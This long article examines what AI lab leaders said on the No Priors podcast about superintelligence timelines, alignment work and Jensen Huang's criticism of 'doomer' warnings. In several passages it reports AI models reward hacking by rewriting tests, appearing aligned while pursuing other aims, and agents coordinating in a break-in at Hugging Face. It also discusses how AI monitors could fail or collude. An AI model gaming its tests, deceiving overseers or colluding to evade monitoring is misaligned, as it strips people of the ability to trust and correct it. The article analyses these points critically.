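# What AI lab leaders said about safety and progress on the No Priors podcast

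## The podcast, its hosts and how they ask about risk

*No Priors* is a weekly podcast in which two technology investors, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, interview people who build, sell and make policy for artificial intelligence. The first full episode, an hour-long interview with Noam Brown, then a research scientist at Meta, came out on 2 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The podcast reached episode 166 in June 2026.

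Founders and senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller developers have appeared on No Priors, and several of them have told the hosts how fast they expect AI to improve and how worried they are about it. Their answers differ widely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, think AI well beyond human ability may come soon and want the safety work done first. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks talk of catastrophe is harmful.

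An episode is usually a single conversation lasting 30 to 50 minutes. Sometimes one host conducts the interview alone, and occasionally Guo and Gil discuss the news without a guest. Guests appear alone or with colleagues rather than rivals, so any challenge to a claim about risk has to come from the hosts.

*No Priors* (2023) is published by Conviction, Guo's investment firm. The standing description on its feed lists four questions for discussion: how far away AGI is, which markets are "at risk for disruption", how commerce, culture and society will change, and what is new in research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Guests set the threshold at different levels, and Conviction has used the term loosely from the start. In its notes to the Brown episode, it wrote that AGI "can beat top players in chess, poker, and,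 now, Diplomacy". The Diplomacy player was Cicero, a bot that Brown had helped build for that one board game.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The meaning of this term also varies. The notes to a July 2025 interview on Conviction's *No Priors* with Misha Laskin, who runs the developer Reflection AI, describe superintelligence as "already" achieved "in an academic sense". Other guests, who give a future date for it, must mean something else. Much of the argument over dates concerns scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt it, though guests on the show usually say "open source".

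### The hosts and their investments

Guo spent nearly a decade at the venture firm Greylock Partners before she founded Conviction. Conviction was an early backer of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and of four companies that sell AI products or services: Harvey (for law firms), Sierra (customer service), Cognition (programming) and Baseten (running models for other businesses). The investments in those four companies are a bet that the big labs will not own every product made with AI.

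Gil co-founded Color Health and Mixer Labs, which Twitter bought, and has invested in more than forty companies now worth at least $1 billion each. The podcast's notes mention two of his AI investments. He took part in a $150 million funding round for Character.AI, whose users chat with invented or famous personalities, and the notes list him and Guo among the investors in Harvey.

The hosts have interviewed leaders of companies in which they hold stakes. They spoke with Noam Shazeer of Character.AI in April 2023, Bret Taylor of Sierra (who also chairs OpenAI's board) in September 2024, the two founders of Harvey separately in February and December 2025, and the head of Baseten in May 2026. The notes for the Shazeer interview and the first Harvey interview disclose the stake.

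None of this is hidden or unusual in venture capital, but it gives the hosts a financial reason to favor some policies over others. An investor whose companies build on other people's models gains when models are cheap, when several suppliers compete, and when some of them give their weights away. A rule that adds a fixed cost to releasing a model would hurt Mistral more than it would hurt Google. So when Gil asks a guest whether the big labs want regulation to squeeze smaller rivals, he may be asking a good question, but he is also asking about something that could cost him and his co-host money.

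According to a podcast directory's entry on *No Priors*, last checked in May 2026, the interview questions lean towards business models and "moat", an investor's word for a lasting advantage over competitors, and away from engineering. The directory recommends the show to founders for this reason.

### Guests from AI developers

The table lists the main guests from companies and laboratories that develop AI models, plus Huang, whose chips most of them use. It gives the post each held at the time.

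| Date | Guest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Noam Brown | Research scientist, Meta |
| 16 February 2023 | Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI |
| 13 April 2023 | Noam Shazeer | Co-founder and CEO, Character.AI |
| November 2023 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI |
| 1 August 2024 | Oriol Vinyals | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| 30 August 2024 | Eric Steinberger | Co-founder and CEO, Magic |
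| 5 September 2024 | Andrej Karpathy | Formerly of OpenAI's founding team and Tesla |
| 7 November 2024 | Jensen Huang | CEO, Nvidia |
| 14 November 2024 | Laurent Sartran, Rishi Mehta, Thomas Hubert | AlphaProof team, Google DeepMind |
| 21 November 2024 | Aidan Gomez | Co-founder and CEO, Cohere |
| 1 May 2025 | Eric Mitchell, Brandon McKinzie | Researchers on the o3 model, OpenAI |
| 12 June 2025 | Ben Mann | Co-founder, Anthropic |
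| 26 June 2025 | Pushmeet Kohli, Matej Balog | Head of science and research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| 17 July 2025 | Misha Laskin | Co-founder and CEO, Reflection AI |
| 8 January 2026 | Jensen Huang | CEO, Nvidia |
| 20 March 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | AI researcher |
| 26 June 2026 | Noam Brown | Research scientist, OpenAI |

Huang's November 2024 appearance was his second. Brown's two appearances span almost the whole run of the show, and he changed employers between them.

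None of the hundred episodes No Priors released between 27 June 2024 and 9 July 2026 has a title that names the chief executives of the three best-known labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The directory entry on *No Priors* lists Altman and Amodei as notable guests, along with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, but gives no dates. If they came on, it was probably before those hundred episodes. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both appeared in June 2026, Zuckerberg to talk about Biohub, the biology research organisation he founded with Priscilla Chan.

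### How the hosts put questions of risk

In the 2023 trailer, the hosts jokingly wonder whether, in ten years, humans will be "forced to please our AGI overlords" or will have "unlocked unlimited capacity for human potential". The joke sets a pattern, because its bad outcome is a science-fiction one that nobody has to answer seriously. Between the two extremes are risks such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, or one that pursues the wrong goal for a while before anybody notices.

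After that, the episode titles rarely mention danger. In the hundred titles from 2024 to 2026, the word "safety" occurs once, for Waymo's driverless cars, and "risk" occurs once, for businesses that AI may disrupt. "Superintelligence" occurs three times, all in 2025. Titles are marketing, so they are weak evidence of what the hosts ask, and the chapter lists are somewhat better. Mostaque's interview in February 2023 ended with a chapter on AI safety that took about eight of its 46 minutes. Mann's interview, more than two years later, has about eight minutes out of 41 under headings on safety, alignment and Anthropic's safety policies. That is a fair share for a show about markets and products, although it would have been strange to give Mann less, since the founders of his company often talk about safety.

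Gil states his own view most clearly in No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026). The automatic transcript numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but the speaker here is Gil. He recalls a "doomsday" streak among people working on AI before the technology really worked. He says those pushing hardest to advance the field were often the most pessimistic about it, "which is very odd. Why would you do both at once?"

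That question deserves an answer, and people at the labs have one. They say that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for people who take the danger seriously to be in the lead. A sceptic can call this self-serving. But Gil put the question to Huang, who does not share the pessimism and has no reason to defend it, rather than to Sutskever or Mann, who would have had to explain themselves.

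Gil also kept talking before he asked a question. He said that the gloomy narrative had taken over part of the media, listed health care, education and productivity as things AI will help with, and added that a shift in technology changes which jobs matter but still leaves more jobs overall. (The transcript has a "That's right" at this point, before any question.) He then asked Huang how he thinks about employment and what "the real narrative" is. This turned a remark about doomsday into a question about jobs, which are a separate worry. News that radiologists are still in work will not reassure somebody who fears losing control of a superintelligent system, and people worried about their jobs may never have thought about extinction. By asking for the "real" narrative, Gil also showed Huang which answer he expected.

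The hosts' follow-ups in this stretch also support Huang's side. Guo points to unmet demand for health care, and Gil adds that accounting and nursing are short of staff. Both points are reasonable, but in an exchange of several minutes neither host brings up a group of workers who have lost out or asks what Huang would expect to see if he were wrong. Gil opens the next topic in much the same way, telling Huang that he has "long been a proponent for open source" and inviting him to share his views on it.

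Gil's other question about risk in that interview was whether the warnings are regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. The suspicion is serious and has a long history in other industries, but the question does little to establish whether AI is dangerous, because it is about the speaker's motive. A lab could profit from new rules whether it had exaggerated a danger or described a real one accurately. To tell these cases apart, a host would have to ask which warning is false, or which proposed rule would burden a startup without reducing any risk. Huang also has an interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the field and would sell fewer if development slowed.

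The hosts do better when they ask for forecasts. In the trailer they promise to get guests to "predict what's next", and they have continued to ask for predictions. In 2023 they asked Brown when AI agents would negotiate with people. They asked the makers of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new algorithms, whether it was already self-improving AI. Laskin spent about six minutes on when artificial superintelligence will arrive, and Mann's episode is titled "Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?" When a guest gives a date, listeners can later check it and hold the guest to it, which they can't do with an opinion about whether pessimists are odd.

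The hosts also raised the opposing case on open models when they interviewed Sriram Krishnan in July 2025. Krishnan, a White House adviser, helped write the American government's AI Action Plan, which encourages open models. The episode's last chapter before the close, about three and a half minutes long, is titled "Understanding the Argument Against Open Source Models". Putting the case against a policy to someone who helped write it is a real test, especially for hosts whose investments would gain from the policy.

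### The Hendrycks episode

On 5 March 2025 Guo devoted an episode to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He is the only guest named in the hundred episode titles who came from an organisation devoted to AI safety. Over the same two years, three episodes featured serving officials of the Trump administration, including Krishnan.

Hendrycks had come to discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he had just written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises it, the paper treats the development of superintelligence as unavoidably a matter of national security. Its best-known idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country raced to build a superintelligence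 that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait, first by cyberattack and then, if that failed, by striking data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that because each government knows the others would do this, all of them should be deterred from a reckless bid. The paper also recommends that governments track advanced chips and keep them away from terrorists and hostile states, and that the United States make more of its own chips to stay competitive.

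Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see how far a project has got and can attack it, and software is easier to hide and copy than a missile silo. A government might also misjudge a rival's progress and attack needlessly.

The chapter list in No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025) shows how Guo divided the 36-minute episode. She spent less than two minutes on safety efforts inside the large labs and about a minute and a half on the difference between alignment and safety. She then spent almost 26 minutes on national security: how states or others might turn AI into a weapon, immigration rules for AI researchers, mutual assured malfunction (five minutes), advice for the new administration, and the security of computing hardware. The rest was about evals, the tests researchers use to measure what models can do. Hendrycks helped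 create "Humanity's Last Exam", one of the hardest evals of that period.

The one safety specialist in two years talked mainly about rivalry between countries, a subject close to what the show's government guests discuss. That was partly his choice, given the paper he had brought. It left little time to discuss the earlier guests from AI labs, or whether their labs are careful enough.

Hendrycks was also advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while running a centre that warns about AI. He would have been a good person to ask why people do both, but Gil did not take part in that episode.

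## The case that superintelligence may be near and safety work cannot wait

Sutskever and Mann both build the technology they warn about, so Gil's question about people who do "both at once" applies to them.

### Sutskever and superalignment

When No Priors released its interview with Sutskever on 2 November 2023, he was four months into superalignment, an OpenAI project he led with the researcher Jan Leike. They had given themselves four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Mollman reported in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023) that Sutskever thought such AI could arrive within ten years. He and Leike had warned in July that it "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

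No Priors lists "his argument for working on AI safety now" among the episode's topics. The case for superalignment starts with how developers align models today. People judge a model's answers, and training favours the ones they approve. In *OpenAI’s Ilya Sutskever Is Concerned that AI Could Get Out of Control*, Desmond quotes Leike's objection that this method assumes people can reliably evaluate what the system is doing. That assumption holds for a one-page summary, which a reader can check against the original, but not for a huge program written by a system cleverer than every programmer alive. The usual method would therefore fail when a failure could do the most damage, and finding a replacement might take years.

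The team had no superhuman model to study, so in its first published experiment, in December 2023, it used GPT-2 as a stand-in for human supervisors and GPT-4, a much newer and stronger model, as a stand-in for the superhuman one. If a weak model can usefully supervise a strong one, people might be able to supervise AI more capable than themselves. GPT-4 performed better than its supervisor but did not reach its full ability. The analogy is limited because GPT-4 had already learned from human text how to do many of the tasks, and no such text exists for problems beyond human understanding. OpenAI also offered grants of up to $2 million for outside research and fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students.

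It is less clear what an aligned superintelligence was supposed to be like. Desmond describes the goal as models that do what their engineers want "and nothing more", which is obedience. The superalignment chapter of the No Priors episode has "Creating Pro Human AI" in its title, which suggests something closer to goodwill. Sutskever talked that way elsewhere. In Time's *Ilya Sutskever*, he says people will not be able to understand these systems, so developers must imprint values on them strongly enough that "they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies". *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a commentary on another interview, also finds that his emphasis differed from that of OpenAI's superalignment documents. In that interview he said little about people steering a superintelligence, beyond comparing the task to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down.

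The two goals can conflict. Parents love their babies but don't take orders from them. An AI that cared about people in this way might overrule them for their own good, while an obedient one would be only as safe as the people giving it orders.

Guo and Gil also spent about two minutes with Sutskever on how to define "digital life", right after a comparison of AI with biological and human intelligence. He has relied heavily on that comparison since. The essay *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* criticises him for assuming, in a 2024 conference talk, that an artificial neuron does the same computing work as a biological one. If it did, a large enough network could in principle do whatever a brain does. The essay calls such theorizing "incredibly simplistic and fanciful", and an artificial neuron, which adds up some numbers and applies a simple function, is indeed a crude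 model of a living cell. But the argument for early safety work doesn't depend on this assumption, because AI could become more capable than people without resembling a brain.

The interview closed with what speeds up and slows down progress. A shortage of text to train on, which had come up as "token scarcity" (a token is a word or part of a word), could slow it. Competition speeds it up. Desmond cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT because it feared Anthropic would get to market first.

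### Altman's removal and the end of the project

Guo and Gil spent seven minutes of the interview on OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a company that capped its investors' profits. The board could dismiss the chief executive if, for example, it thought he was selling dangerous technology too quickly. On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the episode came out, the board dismissed Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, gave him the news.

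The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that safety was central, and that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI. By the following Monday, Sutskever had written that he deeply regretted his part in the decision. Investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, and within days he was back with a different board. The investor Marc Andreessen, who had ridiculed people who fear AI, asked "what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk took up the question, as Mollman recounts in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023).

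There is little evidence that Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO because of the safety concerns he described on No Priors. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever had also held his views on superintelligence for months before the vote, so they do not explain its timing.

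Journalists writing about Sutskever's views that autumn mostly used other sources. Mollman's profile, published the day after the dismissal, takes its quotations from his October interview with MIT Technology Review, and Desmond's December newsletter uses the same interview. Neither mentions No Priors, although Sutskever had discussed superalignment with Guo and Gil more recently.

Sutskever lost his board seat and later left OpenAI, in May 2024. Leike resigned at the same time, complaining that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team that month, ten months into the four-year plan, before the team had solved the problem it was created to solve.

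Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence. He said the name meant "safe like nuclear safety", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which mostly concerns what users post. The company had raised $3 billion by November 2025. By then, Sutskever was telling the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the age of scaling was giving way to an "age of research".

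### Mann's forecast

Mann's No Priors interview, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), came out on 12 June 2025. He said superintelligence by that year was "quite possible". He was more specific on Lenny's Podcast in July. According to the automatic transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he put the "50th percentile chance" of some kind of superintelligence at about 2028, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. The two statements are compatible, but "quite possible" could also describe a one-in-five chance.

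Mann said that he mostly defers to professional forecasters. The transcript names the forecasting site Metaculus, but he then jokes that the forecasters had already bought their domain name when their date slipped to 2028. That fits *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, which the No Priors notes for his episode link to. If he meant *AI 2027*, his 50 percent is partly based on its forecast and isn't a second, independent estimate. His own reasons were that there were easy improvements in training nobody had made yet, and that data centres and their power supply were growing.

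The episode page for Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* also changes Mann's forecast slightly. It describes AGI as "likely coming by 2027-2028", whereas Mann gave even odds on 2028 and was talking about superintelligence.

Mann uses "superintelligence" for something less than many people would. When the interviewer asked how he would recognise it, he cited again his test for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. He also suggested watching for world economic growth above 10 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. At 10 percent, output doubles in about seven years rather than about 23. Passing the test or reaching that growth rate would show that AI had transformed the economy, but neither requires an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything.

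### The economic Turing test

Mann describes the economic Turing test, which he says he did not invent. A manager takes on an agent for a particular job, on a contract of one to three months, then decides whether to hire the agent. If the manager hires the agent and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job.

Passing the test for one job proves little, so Mann extends it to a "market basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Each job counts in proportion to the money paid for it. By his measure, AI becomes transformative when it passes the test for jobs that make up half of the basket's value.

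Suppose an economy has a hundred workers in four jobs, with these invented wages:

| Job | Workers | Wage | Total pay | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 37.5% |
| Nurse | 30 | $80,000 | $2.4 million | 30% |
| Builder | 20 | $70,000 | $1.4 million | 17.5% |
| Customer service agent | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 15% |

An AI that passes for programmers and customer service agents covers 52.5 percent of pay, which is above Mann's threshold. If it passes for builders instead of programmers, the share falls to 32.5 percent, even though each pair of jobs employs fifty of the hundred workers.

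Counting tasks instead of jobs could put the milestone years earlier. On No Priors, Mann spoke of half of economically valuable tasks, and in July of half of "money-weighted jobs". Suppose an AI passes the test for programmers and can also do half of nurses' work by value, mostly records and scheduling. It reaches 52.5 percent again if we count tasks, but stays at 37.5 percent if we count jobs, because no hospital would hire it as a nurse. Mann says the exact threshold doesn't matter much, which is fair for a rough marker of social change but a problem for a forecast with a date.

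The nearest thing to a measurement is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

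That is an enormous rise in thirteen months, and it makes Mann's forecast look much better than when he made it. But it does not mean that AI has covered 41 percent of the economy, or that it is most of the way to Mann's 50. The index covers only freelance work that can be delivered over the internet, so it leaves out nurses and builders. It scores separate projects, each with a brief, whereas a manager who has a contractor for three months also sees how the contractor handles vague instructions, changed plans and last month's mistakes. It also measures the share of projects done well, while Mann measures the share of pay in jobs where the AI gets hired. An agent that succeeded on 41 percent of the projects in every line of work might not pass his test for any job, since few managers would keep a contractor whose work fell short more than half the time. The same score could also come from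 an agent that was excellent at programming and useless at everything else, and that agent could pass his test for programming jobs.

### Mann's case for safety work, and Anthropic's methods

Mann told Lenny's Podcast that things are "overwhelmingly likely to go well", and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. He thinks alignment looks easier than it did when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in about 2016, because language models understand a lot about human values. He still considers safety work urgent because the stakes are high and the field is neglected. He points out that few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. By his estimate, fewer than a thousand people worldwide work on AI safety, in an industry that spends about $300 billion a year on equipment. He thinks it will probably be too late to align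 superintelligence once it exists.

Mann also uses Anthropic's three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. If it is practically impossible, the company should prove that and get the world to slow down. If it is easy, the company should deliver the benefits faster. Mann thinks the truth is probably in between, where research decides the outcome. Anthropic's techniques seem to be working, which suggests alignment is possible, but in laboratory tests models have appeared aligned while pursuing some other aim, which suggests it isn't easy.

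This answers Gil directly. Mann left OpenAI in 2020 because he felt safety was not its first priority. He and his co-founders wanted to do safety research on the most capable models, which meant they had to build them. A critic could accept Mann's numbers and still object that if a 1 percent risk is enough to keep someone off a plane, it is also a reason not to help build the plane faster, yet Mann would press for a slowdown only if alignment proved impossible. Mann would have to give the labs' usual reply, that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

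Reward hacking, which came up in the No Priors interview, is a small present-day example of what can go wrong. It happens when a model earns its training reward without doing the task. For instance, a programming model rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests. Mann said Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model, had moved away from this and towards finishing the work. The problem also affects his economic test, since a manager with only a month to judge might well hire an agent that was good at making its work look finished.

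Anthropic's main alternative to human judges is to train on feedback from AI. In July Mann explained one version, Constitutional AI. The model answers a request, then works out which of a list of written principles apply and whether its answer complies. If it doesn't, the model criticises and rewrites the answer. Anthropic then trains the model to give the improved answer without the steps in between. In a further stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares pairs of answers and its preferences are used as the reward. Some of the principles came from the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, and Anthropic wrote many of the others. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind the rules.

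This partly answers Leike's objection, because a model can read far more than people can and may catch faults they would miss. But someone still has to know that the judging model has good values, and a model that judges its own work may miss the same faults it missed while doing it.

On No Priors in July, Mann explained the AI safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. He placed the company's models of the time at level 3, with some risk of harm but not a great deal. At level 4, a bad actor could use a model to cause significant loss of life. Level 5 could mean extinction, through misuse or through a misaligned model acting by itself. To test whether models would help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic compared people using them with people using Google search. Mann said the level 3 models gave "somewhat significant"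 help.

Early versions of the policy committed Anthropic to hold a model back until the safeguards for its level were ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, drops that unconditional promise. It requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would put less careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but it was just as true when the company made the promise, and publishing a risk report does not prevent Anthropic from releasing a model.

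## The case that warnings of catastrophe do harm

Jensen Huang thinks warnings like Sutskever's and Mann's are doing damage, and he argued this at length in his No Priors interview of 8 January 2026. He has influence with the Trump administration, according to Axios (2026).

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to most AI developers and also releases its own models. On No Priors he mentioned Nemotron, for language, and La-Proteina, for proteins. Nvidia therefore supplies the labs whose leaders issue the warnings and, in a small way, competes with them.

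### "God AI"

Huang uses "God AI" for a single system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He says it may come someday, but on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale. He doesn't think that any company "practically believes" it is close, or that any researcher has a reasonable way to build it. In the meantime, he says, every industry needs ordinary AI, much as it needs computers, so he finds God AI an unhelpful starting point for policy.

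This argument is partly right, because a government that planned only for an all-knowing machine would write poor rules for software that reads hospital scans. But the warnings depend on AI much less capable than God AI. Mann's even odds on 2028 are for AI that transforms the economy, which it could do without knowing any molecular biology. A model that could shut down a power grid would be dangerous even if it knew nothing about proteins.

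Liron Shapira, a critic of the AI industry, called Huang's claim about what companies believe "factually false". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #151* and accused Huang of lying. The accusation is hard to prove because it depends on what Huang meant. He may have been right about most companies if he meant mastery of every kind of information, but he was wrong if he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, since Sutskever founded a company to build it. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", as quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

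Huang also said that if God AI were coming, governments might as well stop making policy, because it would be clever enough to work around any policy. He offered this as a reason to drop the subject. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept the premise and conclude that the rules have to be in place before it arrives, while they can still have an effect. Mann makes a similar argument about alignment.

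### The damage from "doomer" talk

Huang's main complaint is that "very well-respected people" have "painted a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He is especially bothered when they take it to governments, where many officials don't know the technology well. He said that when 90 percent of the message is doom, it scares people away from investing in work that would make AI safer and more useful. He recalled that people had wanted to slow the industry down two years earlier. Instead it invested heavily, and its models got better at reasoning and at tying their answers to verifiable facts.

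Huang's 90 percent is a figure of speech, and the investment has not gone away. Tom's Hardware reported in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (2026) that those four companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned far more for 2026. Huang partly conceded this while talking about energy, shortly before his 90 percent remark. He said that doomer messages lead to policy that may affect the industry, but "there's nothing more powerful than demand".

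The warnings have probably helped direct money toward making AI safer, which Huang could argue is the spending that matters. Worry about safety motivated both OpenAI's superalignment project and the founding of Anthropic. Huang named no safety project that had lost funding because of doomer talk.

Huang's best evidence of harm concerns jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and advised people not to enter the profession. Huang said that AI did spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists went up. He explained this by separating a job's tasks, such as reading scans, from its purpose, which for radiologists is diagnosing disease. Doctors who read scans faster can order more of them, so the hospital treats more patients and hires more radiologists.

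That outcome depends on demand. If each radiologist reads twice as many scans, a hospital needs more radiologists only if the number of scans more than doubles. This may happen in medicine, where many patients wait for care, but may not in a trade whose customers already have all they want. But the example does show how a wrong forecast can hurt people. A student who gave up radiology on Hinton's advice made a mistake, and patients may now wait longer because of it. By May 2026 Huang was arguing that such warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

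The forecast did harm because it was wrong. To apply the same lesson to warnings of catastrophe, Huang would have to show that they are wrong too. His main argument is that God AI is remote.

### Who may ask for regulation

Huang said companies should not go to governments to advocate "regulation on other companies and other industries". He called their intentions "clearly deeply conflicted" because chief executives speak for their own companies. He also asked whether they wanted regulations "to suffocate startups". The automatic transcript attributes those words to a host, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* attributes them to Huang, and they complete his sentence. A moment later, when Gil suggested regulatory capture, Huang said he couldn't guess what they had in mind, though he knew that was the concern.

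Whether a rule hurts small companies more than large ones depends on how it is written. Suppose a new law made every developer pay $5 million for a safety audit. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on the audit, and a startup with $10 million would spend half. But if the law applied only to developers who spend more than $100 million on training a model, the startup would pay nothing. Regulatory capture would then be a poor explanation for the lab's support of the law. Huang didn't discuss any particular proposal.

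His charge of self-interest also applies to him, because Nvidia makes money from the foreign sales he defends. He told Guo and Gil that he spends a lot of time on export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips abroad. He argued that China's military is too smart to rely on American chips, and that Nvidia's foreign sales help pay for America's own forces. Dwarkesh Patel spent 37 minutes of a 2026 interview with him on whether the company should sell AI chips to China.

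Huang can fairly say that he asks for fewer rules on his own industry, not for rules on anyone else's. That distinction suits Nvidia, because it would permit Nvidia's lobbying but rule out Anthropic's. According to the technology site TechSpot, Anthropic argued for tighter export controls in May 2025 and said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnant bellies and shipped them alongside live lobsters, which Nvidia denied. Tighter controls would cost Nvidia sales and might help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors.

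The principle's implications are less clear when a lab asks for rules that bind itself as well as its rivals. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Amodei has since proposed independent safety evaluators for the leading AI companies, including his own.

### Safety as performance, and AI watching AI

"The first part of safety is performance," Huang said. He gave the example of a car, which he said first has to work as advertised 99.999 percent of the time, before anyone worries that a driver might use it as a missile. He added that cars are safer than they were fifty years ago because the technology is better. That is true, but United States law also helped by requiring seat belts in new cars since 1968 and, later, airbags.

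Reliability matters, and even 99.999 percent may not be enough. At that rate, a system that handled a billion requests a day would fail ten thousand times. But a perfectly reliable model can be dangerous too. One that finds flaws in software works as well for an attacker as for the software's owner, and each improvement helps both. A model with the wrong goal might do excellent work as long as that served the goal. Reward hacking makes the problem worse, because a model that cheats can look more reliable than one that doesn't.

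Huang said that AIs could guard against deliberate harm by monitoring each other. When an AI costs almost nothing to run, he argued, millions of others can watch each one. He concluded that cheap AI would be safer, "exactly the opposite" of what people think.

This works only if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses one bad action in ten. Three monitors with unrelated weaknesses would all miss only one in a thousand. Three copies of one model would tend to miss the same actions, so they might still miss nearly one in ten, and adding a million more copies would hardly help. Cheap AI also lets an attacker run more agents.

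AI monitors might even cooperate with the systems they monitor. In "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another, including in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Those agents were not monitors, so the case doesn't show that monitors would collude, but it makes Huang's picture of AIs keeping each other in check harder to take for granted.

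Nvidia now sells protection against such incidents through its Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026) describes the platform's two main parts. OpenShell confines an agent and limits its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from separate Nvidia processors and, according to the company, can stop it within milliseconds of an escape attempt. This separation should make Sentry harder for an agent to disable than a monitor running in the same software. An Nvidia vice president said the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had been using it when they evaluated models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim, but the design is more credible than relying on many identical monitors.

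### How the press reported the interview

Business Insider's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'* was published first, and several other outlets reused its quotations. The article included Huang's remark that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either side, and noted that he named nobody. Nvidia declined to elaborate. But the article's paraphrase, that Huang thought no company should ask a government for more regulation, was broader than what he said. TechSpot repeated this broader version and interpreted it as a reference to Amodei.

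As the story spread, the press turned Huang's complaint about end-of-the-world stories into a complaint about criticism in general. *'People have painted a doomer narrative'*, in Tom's Guide, claimed in its headline that Huang thinks "we shouldn't talk badly about AI", and presented him as objecting mainly to people who warn of unemployment. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* mocked him on the same basis. Huang had made a milder request, for balance between optimism and pessimism.

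The Tom's Hardware headline *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* is misleading for a different reason. Huang said God AI might arrive someday. The word "myth" probably comes from No Priors, whose chapter list includes "The Myth of 'God AI' and Monolithic Models". Wccftech merged a host's comment about the importance of the conversation into a quotation from Huang.

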